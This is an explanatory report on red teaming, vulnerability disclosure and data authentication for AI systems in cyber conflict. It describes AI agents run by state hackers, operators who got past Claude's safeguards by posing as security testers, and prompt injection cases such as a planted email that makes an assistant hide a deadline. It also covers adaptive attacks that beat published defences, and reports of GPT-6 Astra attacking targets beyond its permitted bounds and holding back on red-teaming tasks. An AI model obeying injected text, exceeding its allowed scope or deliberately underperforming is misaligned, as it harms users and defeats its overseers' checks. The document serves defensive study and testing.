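# Red Teaming, Data Authentication and Vulnerability Disclosure for AI Systems in Cyber Conflict

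## Three security practices and the problem of AI in cyber conflict

Engineers use red teaming, data authentication and vulnerability disclosure to keep computer systems secure. In red teaming, people with an organisation's permission attack its systems, staff and procedures as a defined adversary would, so that the organisation can fix the weaknesses they find. Data authentication uses cryptography to check that a file or message came from its stated source and that nobody has altered it since. Formal verification, a related but stricter method, uses mathematical proof to check that a model of a system meets a written specification. Vulnerability disclosure means privately reporting a security weakness to whoever can fix it before anyone publishes the details.

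All three practices are older than modern AI, and engineers are still working out how far they apply to it. This matters most in cyber conflict, where states break into one another's computers to spy, steal or sabotage.

### Where the proposal comes from

The idea of borrowing these practices for AI goes back at least to a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) reported the results in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* and recommended that AI researchers adopt suitable best practices from fields with longer experience of dual-use technology (technology with both peaceful and harmful uses), such as computer security.

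The paper lists six subjects under the heading "Learning from and with the Cybersecurity Community". It makes one demand, that AI developers prioritize extensive use of red teaming, especially in critical systems, and presents the other five subjects as questions. One is to what extent, in what circumstances and for what types of architecture formal verification can prove key properties of AI systems, and whether other methods can reach similar goals. Another is whether the field should set up AI-specific procedures for reporting vulnerabilities in confidence, as software already has. The rest concern forecasting what AI would let attackers do, standard tools for testing AI security, and secure hardware.

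In their appendix, Brundage and colleagues ask harder questions. Can red teams find most serious vulnerabilities, or "is the surface area for attack too broad?" How can organisations share the lessons of an exercise without teaching the attack to others? Should everyone presume AI systems "vulnerable until proven secure", in which case reporting each new weakness privately would serve little purpose? What is the equivalent of "patching" for an AI system? Workshop participants were openly sceptical about formal verification because modern AI systems are so complex, though Brundage and colleagues thought it might be feasible for components, especially hardware.

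Data authentication has no entry of its own among the six. The need for it is easier to see in *AI, Cyberspace, and Nuclear Weapons* (Johnson and Krabill, 2020), which covers a narrower subject, the security of nuclear forces. Commanders of these forces rely on sensor data that they cannot check themselves. Johnson and Krabill closed with two questions that they did not try to answer: what the cyber community could teach people who want to use AI to pre-empt the risks of AI-enabled cyber attacks, and how governments, defence communities, academia and the private sector might work together on it.

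### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

Suppose an air base registers its visitors with a small program. The program sets aside room in memory for a name of 64 characters, and the programmer forgot to check how much people type. A longer name spills over into neighbouring memory, where the program keeps track of what to do next. The missing check is a vulnerability, a weakness that an attacker can use to break the system's security. A specially built name that makes the program run the attacker's commands is an exploit, a working method of using the vulnerability. The vendor's repair, here one added line that rejects long names, is a patch. Until users can get a patch, the vulnerability is a zero-day. (Usage varies: Brundage and colleagues use the word for any vulnerability not yet publicly known, so that defenders have had zero days to prepare.)

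How much the missing check matters depends on the threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they want and what they can do. If only the receptionist can reach the keyboard, a bored visitor is no danger, but a foreign intelligence service is a danger if it can bribe the receptionist or reach the program over the base's network.

Patches also help attackers, because anyone can compare the old code with the new to find the vulnerability that was fixed. Criminals and spies have long done this by hand. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that Google's analysts found doing it unattended. Its AI agents watch widely used software for patches, infer what each one fixes, draft an exploit and run it against machines. Google also counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11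 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The count alone does not show how much of the rise comes from AI.

Unlike the visitor program, a trained model has no faulty line to correct. A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure gradually adjusts until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples. An image classifier takes an image *x* and computes a score *f*(*x*) between 0 and 1 for, say, "military aircraft", and the software around it raises an alert if the score passes a threshold *t*. Nobody wrote a description of a military aircraft into the classifier, and whatever it has learned about how one looks is spread across all its parameters. An engineer who finds an image that the classifier has mislabelled can retrain the model on more examples, screen its inputs or move the threshold, but each remedy can create problems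 elsewhere. For example, raising *t* to prevent false alerts on airliners lets more military aircraft through without an alert.

The errors are also statistical. A classifier that is right on 99.9 percent of test images is wrong on one in a thousand, which may be tolerable if the errors fall at random. But an adversary will search for an image that the classifier gets wrong, or build one. For this reason, people who work on AI security often speak of flaws, a wider class than vulnerabilities that includes any condition or behaviour that lets someone violate a safety or security policy. Machine learning software can also have older kinds of weakness, such as memory overflows, as Brundage and colleagues pointed out, just like the visitor program.

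### Target, tool and source of information

In cyber conflict, AI is first of all a target. Someone who breaks into a military AI system may want to corrupt its behaviour or steal it, and Johnson and Krabill warned that a thief could take both the algorithms and large stores of intelligence data. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes one such theft. A Russian espionage group took the complete development kit of a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it, recovering the product's architecture, its list of parts and its suppliers. Google has also found, according to Cybersecurity Dive, that hackers are targeting companies' proprietary AI models to steal credentials and take over the companies' cloud computing.

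AI is also a tool for both attackers and defenders. Attackers use it to find weaknesses, write exploits and sort stolen data. Defenders use it to spot unusual network activity and find holes in their own code. Johnson and Krabill expected AI to let low-skilled attackers do what had taken large teams of experts.

They worried most about a third role, AI as a source of information for people making decisions. In one of their fictional scenarios, State A hires hackers to produce a deepfake (a fabricated video or recording) of State B's commanders planning a first strike on State C. The hackers leak it into State C's AI-assisted intelligence system. State C escalates and State B retaliates, without State A using a weapon.

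The scenario rests on an argument that Johnson (2019) had made at greater length in *The AI-cyber nexus*, that AI-enhanced hacking raises the risk of unintended nuclear escalation because nuclear and conventional forces are entangled and war is speeding up. Early in an intrusion, the victim usually cannot tell spying from preparation for an attack. In a crisis, a government that suspects intruders in its nuclear command network may conclude that it must use its weapons or lose them, whether or not the intruders could actually do anything. Johnson and Krabill noted that Chinese analysts appear to regard even pure espionage against their nuclear command network as highly escalatory, while Russian analysts tend to think their own network is well isolated.

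They conceded in 2020 that AI's effect on nuclear security was still largely theoretical. Their predictions about hacking have proved more accurate than most forecasts that old.

### An espionage campaign run by AI agents

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the fullest public account of a state group delegating an operation to AI. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group, and it confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

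The operators built a framework that split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. To get past the model's training against causing harm, the operators posed as a red team, claiming that they worked for security firms and were carrying out defensive tests.

A human chose the target. Claude then mapped the target's network, found a vulnerability, wrote an exploit and checked that it would work, which took one to four hours. A human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the break-in. Humans also approved the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, at peak rates of several operations a second. Claude mostly used standard open-source security testing tools. It often overstated what it had found and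 sometimes made things up, including passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

A year later the obstacle looks smaller. According to Google, no human was involved at any stage of the attack that Otto described, though Google did not name a group or state behind it. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike caught another Chinese state-backed group, which it calls Vapor Panda, working on a much larger scale. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) says the group used ARTEX, a framework that automates security testing with AI agents, along with the Chinese model DeepSeek and a second commercial model. Kapko's *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (2026) reports that in 11 days the group targeted more than 200 organisations,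 including foreign ministries and defence and intelligence agencies, in at least 14 countries. With ARTEX the group could run more than 1,500 commands an hour, while human intruders typically type up to 40.

Kapko's figure of about 140 compromised organisations combines intrusions that CrowdStrike confirmed with others in which it had only moderate confidence. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed what the attackers did once inside at nine organisations. All these accounts come from companies with a stake in the subject. CrowdStrike sells defences, for example, and Anthropic could see only the use of its own models. Still, Anthropic, Google and CrowdStrike each saw different attackers, and all three report that AI agents now do most of the work in some real intrusions.

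Google's analysts found that the new AI tools were fast but noisy, leaving plenty of traces for investigators. Johnson and Krabill expected AI to make attacks stealthier, and on this point they may have been wrong, at least so far.

### What changes when the attacker is a state

Most security practice assumes an attacker who wants money and will move on to an easier victim, but states often won't. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, credits them with some of the most advanced and secretive capabilities in the world, large teams, and networks of machines that they can deny controlling. For example, the Russian group in Anthropic's 2026 report tried to reach Ukrainian officials and drone makers by first compromising at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. It then redirected the guests' traffic to its own servers and tried to infect their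 phones and laptops. When a security product detected one of the group's programs, AI agents rewrote the program until the product no longer detected it.

Secrecy also constrains the defender. Jason Healey, Divyam Nandrajog and Robert Jervis include heavy classification in their collection of 48 features of the character of cyber conflict, and Lohn considers how AI might change each one. A software company can invite strangers to test its product and publish what they find, but a defence ministry that did the same with its air-warning system would reveal the flaws to its enemies. As a result, fewer people look for flaws in the system, and outsiders have little way to judge the ministry's assurances about it.

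It is also hard to determine who carried out a cyberattack. Around the start of November 2026, hackers tampered with refrigeration systems at dozens of European grocery stores in a single night. Sabin (2026), in *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare*, quoted a former FBI cyber official who called Russia "a reasonable first suspect". Investigators of similar incidents at American military bases suspected Iran, and some observers saw possible Iranian ties in Europe too. No clear evidence connects these attacks with AI. But Anthropic's analysts say that an operation's sophistication, one of the clues investigators used to rely on, is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it, because a lone hacker with good AI tools can look like an intelligence service.

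Doubt about who is responsible is tolerable when there are weeks to investigate. But operators at the North American Aerospace Defense Command, the joint US and Canadian air-warning organisation, have less than three minutes to assess and confirm the first signs of an incoming attack, according to open sources cited by Johnson and Krabill. Forensic teams can't work that fast, so any check on the data has to be in place beforehand.

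Disclosure depends on the finder wanting the flaw fixed, but a government that finds one in a rival's system may prefer to keep it secret.

### A running example: the misread airliner

In Johnson and Krabill's second scenario, State A feeds false signals to State B's sensors and automated target recognition, so that a human-supervised weapon system mistakes a civilian object, such as an airliner, for a military target. The supervisors do not notice in time, and State B escalates by accident.

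A milder version will serve as an example throughout. A classifier labels images from an air-surveillance sensor and alerts a duty officer when its score for "military aircraft" passes a threshold. It cannot fire anything. An adversary wants the classifier to label an airliner as military at a time the adversary chooses, and could attack any of the system's six parts.

| Part | What it does | What an adversary might try |
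|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Produces an image of an object in the air | Give it a false scene to record |
| Link | Carries the image to the command post | Alter or replace the image on the way |
| Training data | Labelled images from which the classifier learned | Plant misleading examples (data poisoning) |
| Model file | Holds the trained parameters | Swap the file, or steal it and search for errors |
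| Software | Runs the model, applies the threshold, displays the alert | Exploit an ordinary vulnerability |
| Officer | Reads the alert and decides whether to pass it on | Mislead or hurry the officer |

The assumed attacker is a hostile intelligence service with several years, a large budget and perhaps a stolen copy of the model file. It needs to succeed only once and would like someone else to be blamed. The officer has a few minutes, and much depends on whether the screen shows the image itself or only the label, because Johnson and Krabill thought the false image in their scenario would be unlikely to fool a person looking at it.

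## What red teaming is and how security services practise it

A red team carries out an authorised attack on a system's operators and procedures as well as its machines. In the air-surveillance system, it would try to get a false alert past the duty officer, as a hostile intelligence service might. An engineer who tested each of the system's six parts separately might still not know whether such an attack would work.

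The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary, which contains the American government's official definition, defines a *red team* as a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities". The team aims to improve an organisation's security by demonstrating what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders. In NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, the defenders are called the blue team and typically have to defend against attacks over a significant period, in realistic working conditions and under agreed rules.

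Red teaming depends on the target's permission as much as on method. The hackers who told Claude in 2025 that they were security testers had a red team's tools and techniques, but none of their targets had agreed to a test.

### Red teaming and its neighbours

A red team pursues the same goal as the adversary it imitates and takes the easiest route, which may be a phone call. People often use the term more loosely for any test that involves an attacker. The most similar of these is the penetration test, which the University at Albany (2019) defines as security testing in which authorised evaluators mimic real attacks to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network. Penetration testers have usually finished once they get in, whereas a red team must still reach the adversary's goal.

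Applied to the air-surveillance system, the main kinds of test compare as follows. (In a bug bounty, the owner pays outsiders for vulnerabilities they report.)

| Activity | Question | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Does any computer here run software with a known vulnerability? | Unknown vulnerabilities, and whether an attacker could use the known ones to reach the classifier |
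| Penetration test | Can a skilled attacker get past the security of this server or network? | Usually the staff, and whether anyone would notice |
| Benchmark evaluation | How often does the classifier label a fixed set of images correctly? | An adversary who chooses or builds the images |
| Audit | Does the unit follow its written rules, such as those on who may replace the model file? | Whether the rules would stop an attack |
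| Bug bounty | What can outsiders find if they are free to look? | Systems too secret to show them, and whatever nobody bothers to examine |
| Red team exercise | Could this adversary make the officer pass on a false alert, and would anyone catch it in time? | Other adversaries, and routes the team did not try |

Which of the six is best depends on what the commander wants to know. For checking whether every machine has its patches, a scan is better than a red team exercise because it is cheaper and covers all the machines.

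### How an engagement runs

An engagement starts from a threat model. In this case, the attacker is the hostile intelligence service that wants an airliner labelled as military. The sponsor and the red team agree in advance what would count as success.

The team then needs written authorisation, which can be hard to get because the sensor, the link and the command post's network may have different owners. Under the US Department of Defense (DoD) instruction on cyber red teams (2024), the official responsible for a network must authorise a team's access to it for specific events. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American signals intelligence, certifies each team, and US Cyber Command accredits it to work across the department's networks.

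The rules of engagement set out what the team may and may not attack, when, and by what means. NSA's *Red Cell Rules of Engagement* (2016) covered an exercise in which its hackers attacked networks defended by teams from several schools. The rules bound every attacker, and each had to sign a statement that they had read and understood them. NSA's *White Cell Rules of Engagement* (2016) barred the referees from telling one school which methods the attackers had used against another.

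The team then plans its attack using intelligence about the adversary, a practice called adversary emulation. For American military teams, the Defense Intelligence Agency compiles profiles of real groups and their methods. Many teams also use ATT&CK, the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of methods that investigators have seen in real intrusions. It groups these methods, called techniques, by tactic, meaning the attacker's immediate aim, such as getting in, stealing passwords or moving from one machine to the next. A team playing a group that tricks helpdesks into resetting passwords will try the helpdesk even if it has a cleverer idea. This is partly to guard against what intelligence analysts call mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary shares one's own values, perceptions and goals. For example, an engineer who would never bribe a receptionist may not think to test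 whether an attacker could.

Most defenders usually don't know that a test is under way. A few trusted agents on their side do, and under the DoD instruction they sign non-disclosure agreements first. Their main job is deconfliction, which means telling the test apart from real attacks. Without them, the blue team might raise a national alarm over an exercise or, worse, let a real intruder through, thinking it was part of the test. *Red Team Rules of Engagement (RoE)*, a guide from the security testing company Cobalt, also recommends a kill switch for halting the test. On a live air-warning system, the team would have to stop at once if a false alert were about to leave the command post or if a real unidentified aircraft appeared.

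At the debrief, the attackers go through what they did hour by hour while the defenders compare it with their logs to establish which steps set off an alarm, who saw it and what they did. The unit then makes repairs and the red team attacks again, since a repair may block the exact commands the team used but leave the route open. DoD requires its components to document what they did about every vulnerability a red team identified, though they may accept the risk.

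### Eligible Receiver 97

The best-known American exercise took place over four days in June 1997. According to the National Security Archive, a non-governmental research group at George Washington University, an NSA red team played hostile forces from North Korea, Iran and Cuba.

Only part of the attack was real. Security Magazine's *Four Days in June* explains that the attacks on power grids and 911 emergency systems in eight American cities were a tabletop game, in which participants work through events without touching the actual systems. The team did break into US Pacific Command's computers and take control of them. The journalist Fred Kaplan, whose account SC Magazine summarised, wrote that the team used only commercially available equipment and software and reached the National Military Command Center on the first day. Many of the military systems had very simple passwords or required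 no login. The exercise therefore provided strong evidence about the military's own networks, but almost none about whether hackers could black out a city.

Eight months later, real intruders, who turned out to be teenagers, broke into military computers in an episode code-named Solar Sunrise. A Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing concluded that the case confirmed the findings of Eligible Receiver: legal issues remained unresolved, there was no effective warning system, and intrusion detection was insufficient. Eligible Receiver had more effect on the Pentagon's organisation than on these weaknesses. The National Security Archive credits the exercise with leading directly to the body that eventually became Cyber Command.

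### Compulsory tests for banks

British financial regulators have used a red teaming programme called CBEST since 2014, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*. Testers attack the live systems of large banks, insurers and market infrastructures. They imitate adversaries that specialist intelligence companies consider plausible and severe threats to the firm being tested.

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests, in which the regulators counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. The testers often imitated highly capable state groups, but an ordinary criminal could have exploited many of the same weaknesses. They found unpatched systems, passwords in spreadsheets and shared folders, accounts with far too much access, and helpdesks that barely checked who was calling. The firms had rated their own handling of threat intelligence above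 target in every area. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* quotes the regulators as saying their findings "continue to highlight gaps" in basic defences. Because the regulators publish only combined results, outsiders can't tell whether any one bank is improving.

The European Central Bank (ECB) has a similar framework, TIBER-EU. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025) describes how the framework was revised to match the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU law on the resilience of financial firms' computer systems. TIBER-EU is guidance, but DORA requires the firms that regulators identify to run such tests at least every three years. The ECB is the responsible authority for the most significant banks, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Cybersecurity ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* explains. The revised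 framework also requires purple teaming, according to Law360's *ECB's TIBER-EU 2.0* (2025). In purple teaming, attackers and defenders work together openly to find problems, fix them and check the fixes.

### American military red teams in 2025

The Pentagon's testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), sponsors red team attacks on the armed forces' networks. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) records more than 70 assessments in the year to September 2025. In nine of them, teams tested the physical security of military facilities, and at several they found weaknesses that would have let an intruder attack the computers inside. In six long-running campaigns, red teams used access to one command's network to prepare attacks in another part of the world, as a state attacker might.

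Detailed results are classified. The public findings include many problems that arise after someone has noticed an attack, such as poor incident reporting from ships, intelligence that the services did not share with each other, and confusion over how to deploy cyber protection teams. Commanders also remained wary of simulated attacks that might disrupt their training, and allowed only controlled, low-impact effects. The exercises therefore provide little evidence about an adversary who wants to do as much damage as possible.

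DOT&E also observed that red teams were finding it harder to gain and keep access, and added that the teams needed more resources. Its *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* review for 2022 had already warned that shortages of staff and money limited DOT&E's ability to test against simulated state attackers. The published results do not show whether defences have improved or the teams have fallen behind the states they imitate.

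### Three doubtful cases

A red team exercise doesn't have to surprise the defenders to fit the definition, but if they know the date, it is poor evidence of their everyday vigilance. US Navy ships reported more cyber incidents during red team attacks in 2025, and DOT&E attributed the increase to an embedded team of defenders and the planned responses they circulated before each assessment. The improvement may be real, but it was measured on crews who had just received instructions, and a crew on an ordinary night might do worse.

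A test that excludes staff is a penetration test, even if its sponsor calls it red teaming. Staff and helpdesks were among the attack routes into the banks, and the Bank of England's report describes how a real criminal group, Scattered Spider, persuaded helpdesk workers to reset passwords. In the airliner example, a test without the duty officer could show that the classifier mislabels an image, but not that a false alert would go any further.

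A team that reports to the unit it attacks can still be a genuine red team, and it may know the system better than any outsider. But the commander embarrassed by its findings also decides who hears about them. DoD's instruction addresses this by sending findings to Cyber Command and other bodies outside the unit. However, the Pentagon has cut the staff available for outside scrutiny. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E reduced from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. The number had risen to 45 by September. Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, found that DOT&E had built up new cyber and space units faster than most of its other parts. It warned that weapons could now reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but it did not identify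 a case where this had happened.

### What a red team misses, and what nobody repairs

Security practitioners' main criticism of red teaming is that each exercise tests only what one team thinks of at the time. If each team has a 30 percent chance of finding a certain way in, three teams working independently would all miss it about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). Real teams are not independent, because they learn from the same courses and use many of the same tools. Emulation is also biased towards known attacks. ATT&CK records methods that attackers have already been caught using, so a team that follows it closely will not rehearse an attack that nobody has noticed yet.

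Practitioners reply that red teaming was never meant to certify a system as secure. A successful attack proves that a route is open, but a failed one proves much less. Practitioners also try to widen the range of attacks tested. The Bank of England strongly encourages firms to change testers between assessments, and regulators will question firms that don't. DOT&E's long campaigns give attackers more time than a single exercise would.

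The other complaint, that findings go unrepaired, is harder to answer. In *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (DoD OIG, 2020), the Pentagon's inspector general checked whether the department had corrected problems with its red teams that an earlier audit had identified. DoD wrote its 2024 instruction partly to close gaps that the 2020 audit found. In July 2026 the same office, now DoW OIG (2026) because the department calls itself the Department of War, reviewed 12 of its reports from the previous seven years and found recurring trouble with scanning networks for vulnerabilities, mitigating them and installing updates on time. Better red teams would not solve this, since a routine scan can find a missing update.

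Purple teaming, in which attackers and defenders work together, is the most practical answer so far to slow repairs. According to the notes in Carahsoft's *TechNet Cyber 2025* (2025), Pentagon cybersecurity official Randy Resnick said that fixes often took nine months or more to arrive when repair traditionally followed the attack. Purple teams could make fixes while the attackers were still at work. But defenders who work alongside the attackers can't show whether they would have noticed them, so an organisation that also wants to test detection has to run a covert test as well.

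## Red teaming AI systems: methods, results and what a pass shows

Red teams can't count on repeating a successful attack on an AI model. The attack may work once and then fail on the next ten tries, whereas a way into a bank's network usually keeps working until somebody closes it. A model can also cause harm while every password and firewall around it holds.

Most published tests concern large language models, which take text (and often images) as input and produce text. Testers mainly try two kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its developer trained it to refuse, such as explaining how to build a weapon. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. Agents, which are models that can use tools such as an email account, are especially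 exposed to injection because they read strangers' messages and can act on them.

### Why models are hard to test

Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had tested more than 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what the team still does not know after finding a prompt that produces a harmful answer. A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so one harmful answer does not show how often the prompt will produce another. Nobody understands how large models work well enough to say why the prompt worked or which others would. People may even disagree about whether the answer was harmful. An ordinary software vulnerability is usually reproducible, and its severity is easier to judge.

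Testers therefore have to count failures, which takes many trials. In one operation, Microsoft's team asked an image generator for pictures of a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. The team sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. A single picture of a female secretary and a male boss would not have shown whether the generator was biased.

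AI systems also accept a much wider range of inputs than most software. A tester can list the main ways to misuse a form that asks for a visitor's name, but a chatbot accepts anything people can write, in any language, and often pictures too. One model that Microsoft tested usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the team put the instructions on an image. More capable models can be more vulnerable. Large models can understand instructions in encodings that small models cannot read, and the larger models in Microsoft's Phi-3 series were better at following instructions, which may also make them easier to jailbreak.

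Some harms can occur without an attacker. Microsoft's testers played users who had lost a relative or were thinking of harming themselves, to see how a chatbot would respond. An AI agent may also do something that nobody asked for. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how the model, when asked only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, sometimes attacked targets outside the permitted bounds. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the victim gets from somebody else. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects.

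### Testing the model and testing the system

AISI ran those simulations with Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such activity, switched off. The 29.2 percent therefore applies only to the model, whereas customers use a system that also includes filters, databases, other software and people. A filter might stop most of what Astra attempted, but a rarer failure might become a disaster if an agent has too much access.

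Microsoft's red team has found serious problems that testing a model alone would not reveal. One AI product for processing videos used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common open-source video tool. An attacker could have uploaded a malicious video file to reach the company's internal resources. Microsoft updated the tool and isolated it from the network. In another operation, the team used prompt injections in little-used languages to discover a product's internal functions, got the model to write a script that called them, and ran the script to extract private user data. The attack used the model and then ordinary software, so a team that tested only one of them would have missed it.

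In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that AI red teaming is a branch of cyber red teaming. They reason that adversaries attack the weakest part of a system, whether or not it is AI, so a team that attacks only the AI, or everything except the AI, is not emulating an adversary. To show how little the work of the two groups of testers overlaps, they draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. None of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported agreeing terms with the target beforehand, scanning it, or exploiting its conventional software.

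If the two groups merged, AI testers would gain explicit threat models, rules of engagement, well-maintained tools and established ways of reporting findings. Cyber teams would gain people who understand how models fail. Cyber teams would also have to get used to flaws that have no patch, though Sinha and colleagues point out that they have some practice. Engineers have no general fix for Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors, or for the insecure protocol that routes traffic across the internet. They patch particular exploits where they can and add other layers of defence.

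People who disagree say that AI differs in kind from other software. They want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate bug bounties, and they worry that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing fast. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers ignore the distinction. This reply works less well for harms that involve no attacker, such as those to a grieving user or from a biased image generator. For these harms, Sinha and colleagues advise red teams to consult psychologists and sociologists, which partly concedes that AI differs from other software.

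Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, also think that current practice focuses too narrowly on models, but they partly blame cybersecurity. Red teaming began in military war games as a way to challenge a plan before anyone acted on it. In their view, security testers turned it into a purely adversarial exercise, and AI companies then narrowed it further to finding bad outputs from a finished model. They propose red teaming at seven stages of a system's life, from inception to retirement. At inception, for example, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. They also admit that cybersecurity's methods may not transfer well to systems that behave probabilistically.

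Both papers are convincing about published research but less so about what companies do, since companies publish little of their red teaming and Microsoft's team, at least, attacks whole systems. The broader proposal also makes it hard to say when an organisation has failed to red team a system, if every critical question anyone asks between the system's inception and retirement counts as red teaming.

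### Two public competitions

The largest published test of AI agents ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. In one scenario, a participant got a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. An automated judge scored the attempts, and experts from government institutes heard appeals.

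More than 62,000 attempts, about 3.4 percent, succeeded. The paper's headline rate is higher, at 12.7 percent, because it is calculated per user session. Participants succeeded much more often when they hid instructions in data the agent would read (27.1 percent of sessions) than when they addressed the agent directly (5.7 percent). Every model failed repeatedly. Zou and colleagues then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. The models broke their rules in 20 to 60 percent of scenarios with one try per scenario, and most did so in nearly all scenarios with ten tries. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack.

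Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a later competition in which attacks also had to stay hidden from the user. In one scenario, a planted email tells an assistant to mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user then sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped with the analysis, noted in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that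 more capable models were not consistently harder to attack.

The overall success rate per attempt was 3.2 percent, close to the 2025 rate of 3.4 percent. This does not show that agents had stopped improving, because the models, scenarios and conditions for success were all different. Developers have since replaced many of the models. Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this type, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A real attacker would often have to guess, but may also have more than three weeks and a better team, so the bound holds only for attackers with similar skill and effort.

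### Attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks, but a real attacker studies the defence and changes the attack until it works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used attacks adapted in this way to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most with reported attack success rates near zero. In each attack, the attacker proposed inputs, scored how close each came to working, and altered the best ones for the next round. Nasr and colleagues used mathematical optimisation, language models that learned from feedback, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. They got past most of the defences more than 90 percent of the time.

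| Defence | Idea behind it | How often attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% with standard attacks; above 95% with adaptive ones |
| MetaSecAlign | Train the model on examples of attacks | 2% with standard attacks; 96% with adaptive ones |
| Four filter models | Have a separate model screen for attacks | 71% against one filter; above 90% against the other three |
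| MELON | Run the agent again with a harmless request and see whether it takes the same actions | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

CAISI had found the same pattern on a smaller scale. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* tested an agent running on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had resisted earlier attacks well. The best existing attack worked 11 percent of the time. CAISI and AISI then developed new attacks on one set of tasks and tried them on another, and the best of these worked 81 percent of the time.

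Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous conditions, including plenty of computing power and, for attacks on filters, the filter's confidence scores. A casual criminal would not have all this. But security engineers conventionally assume that an attacker knows the design, which is sensible when the attacker is a state with good spies. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having because they stop unsophisticated attackers. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that developers also need designs that limit what a hijacked agent can do, instead of relying on the model to resist.

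Human testers still outperformed automated methods in 2025. On a subset of scenarios that both attempted, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. Automation has since improved, and in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

In automated red teaming, the attacking model can score well without finding anything useful. One of Nasr and colleagues' attackers learned to repeat a phrase many times because the target was then likely to echo it, which raised the score but showed nothing about the defence. An attacking model may also hold back. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Astra underperformed on safety research tasks that included red teaming. A developer who used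 such a model for red teaming could think the target was more secure than it is.

### What zero failures can show

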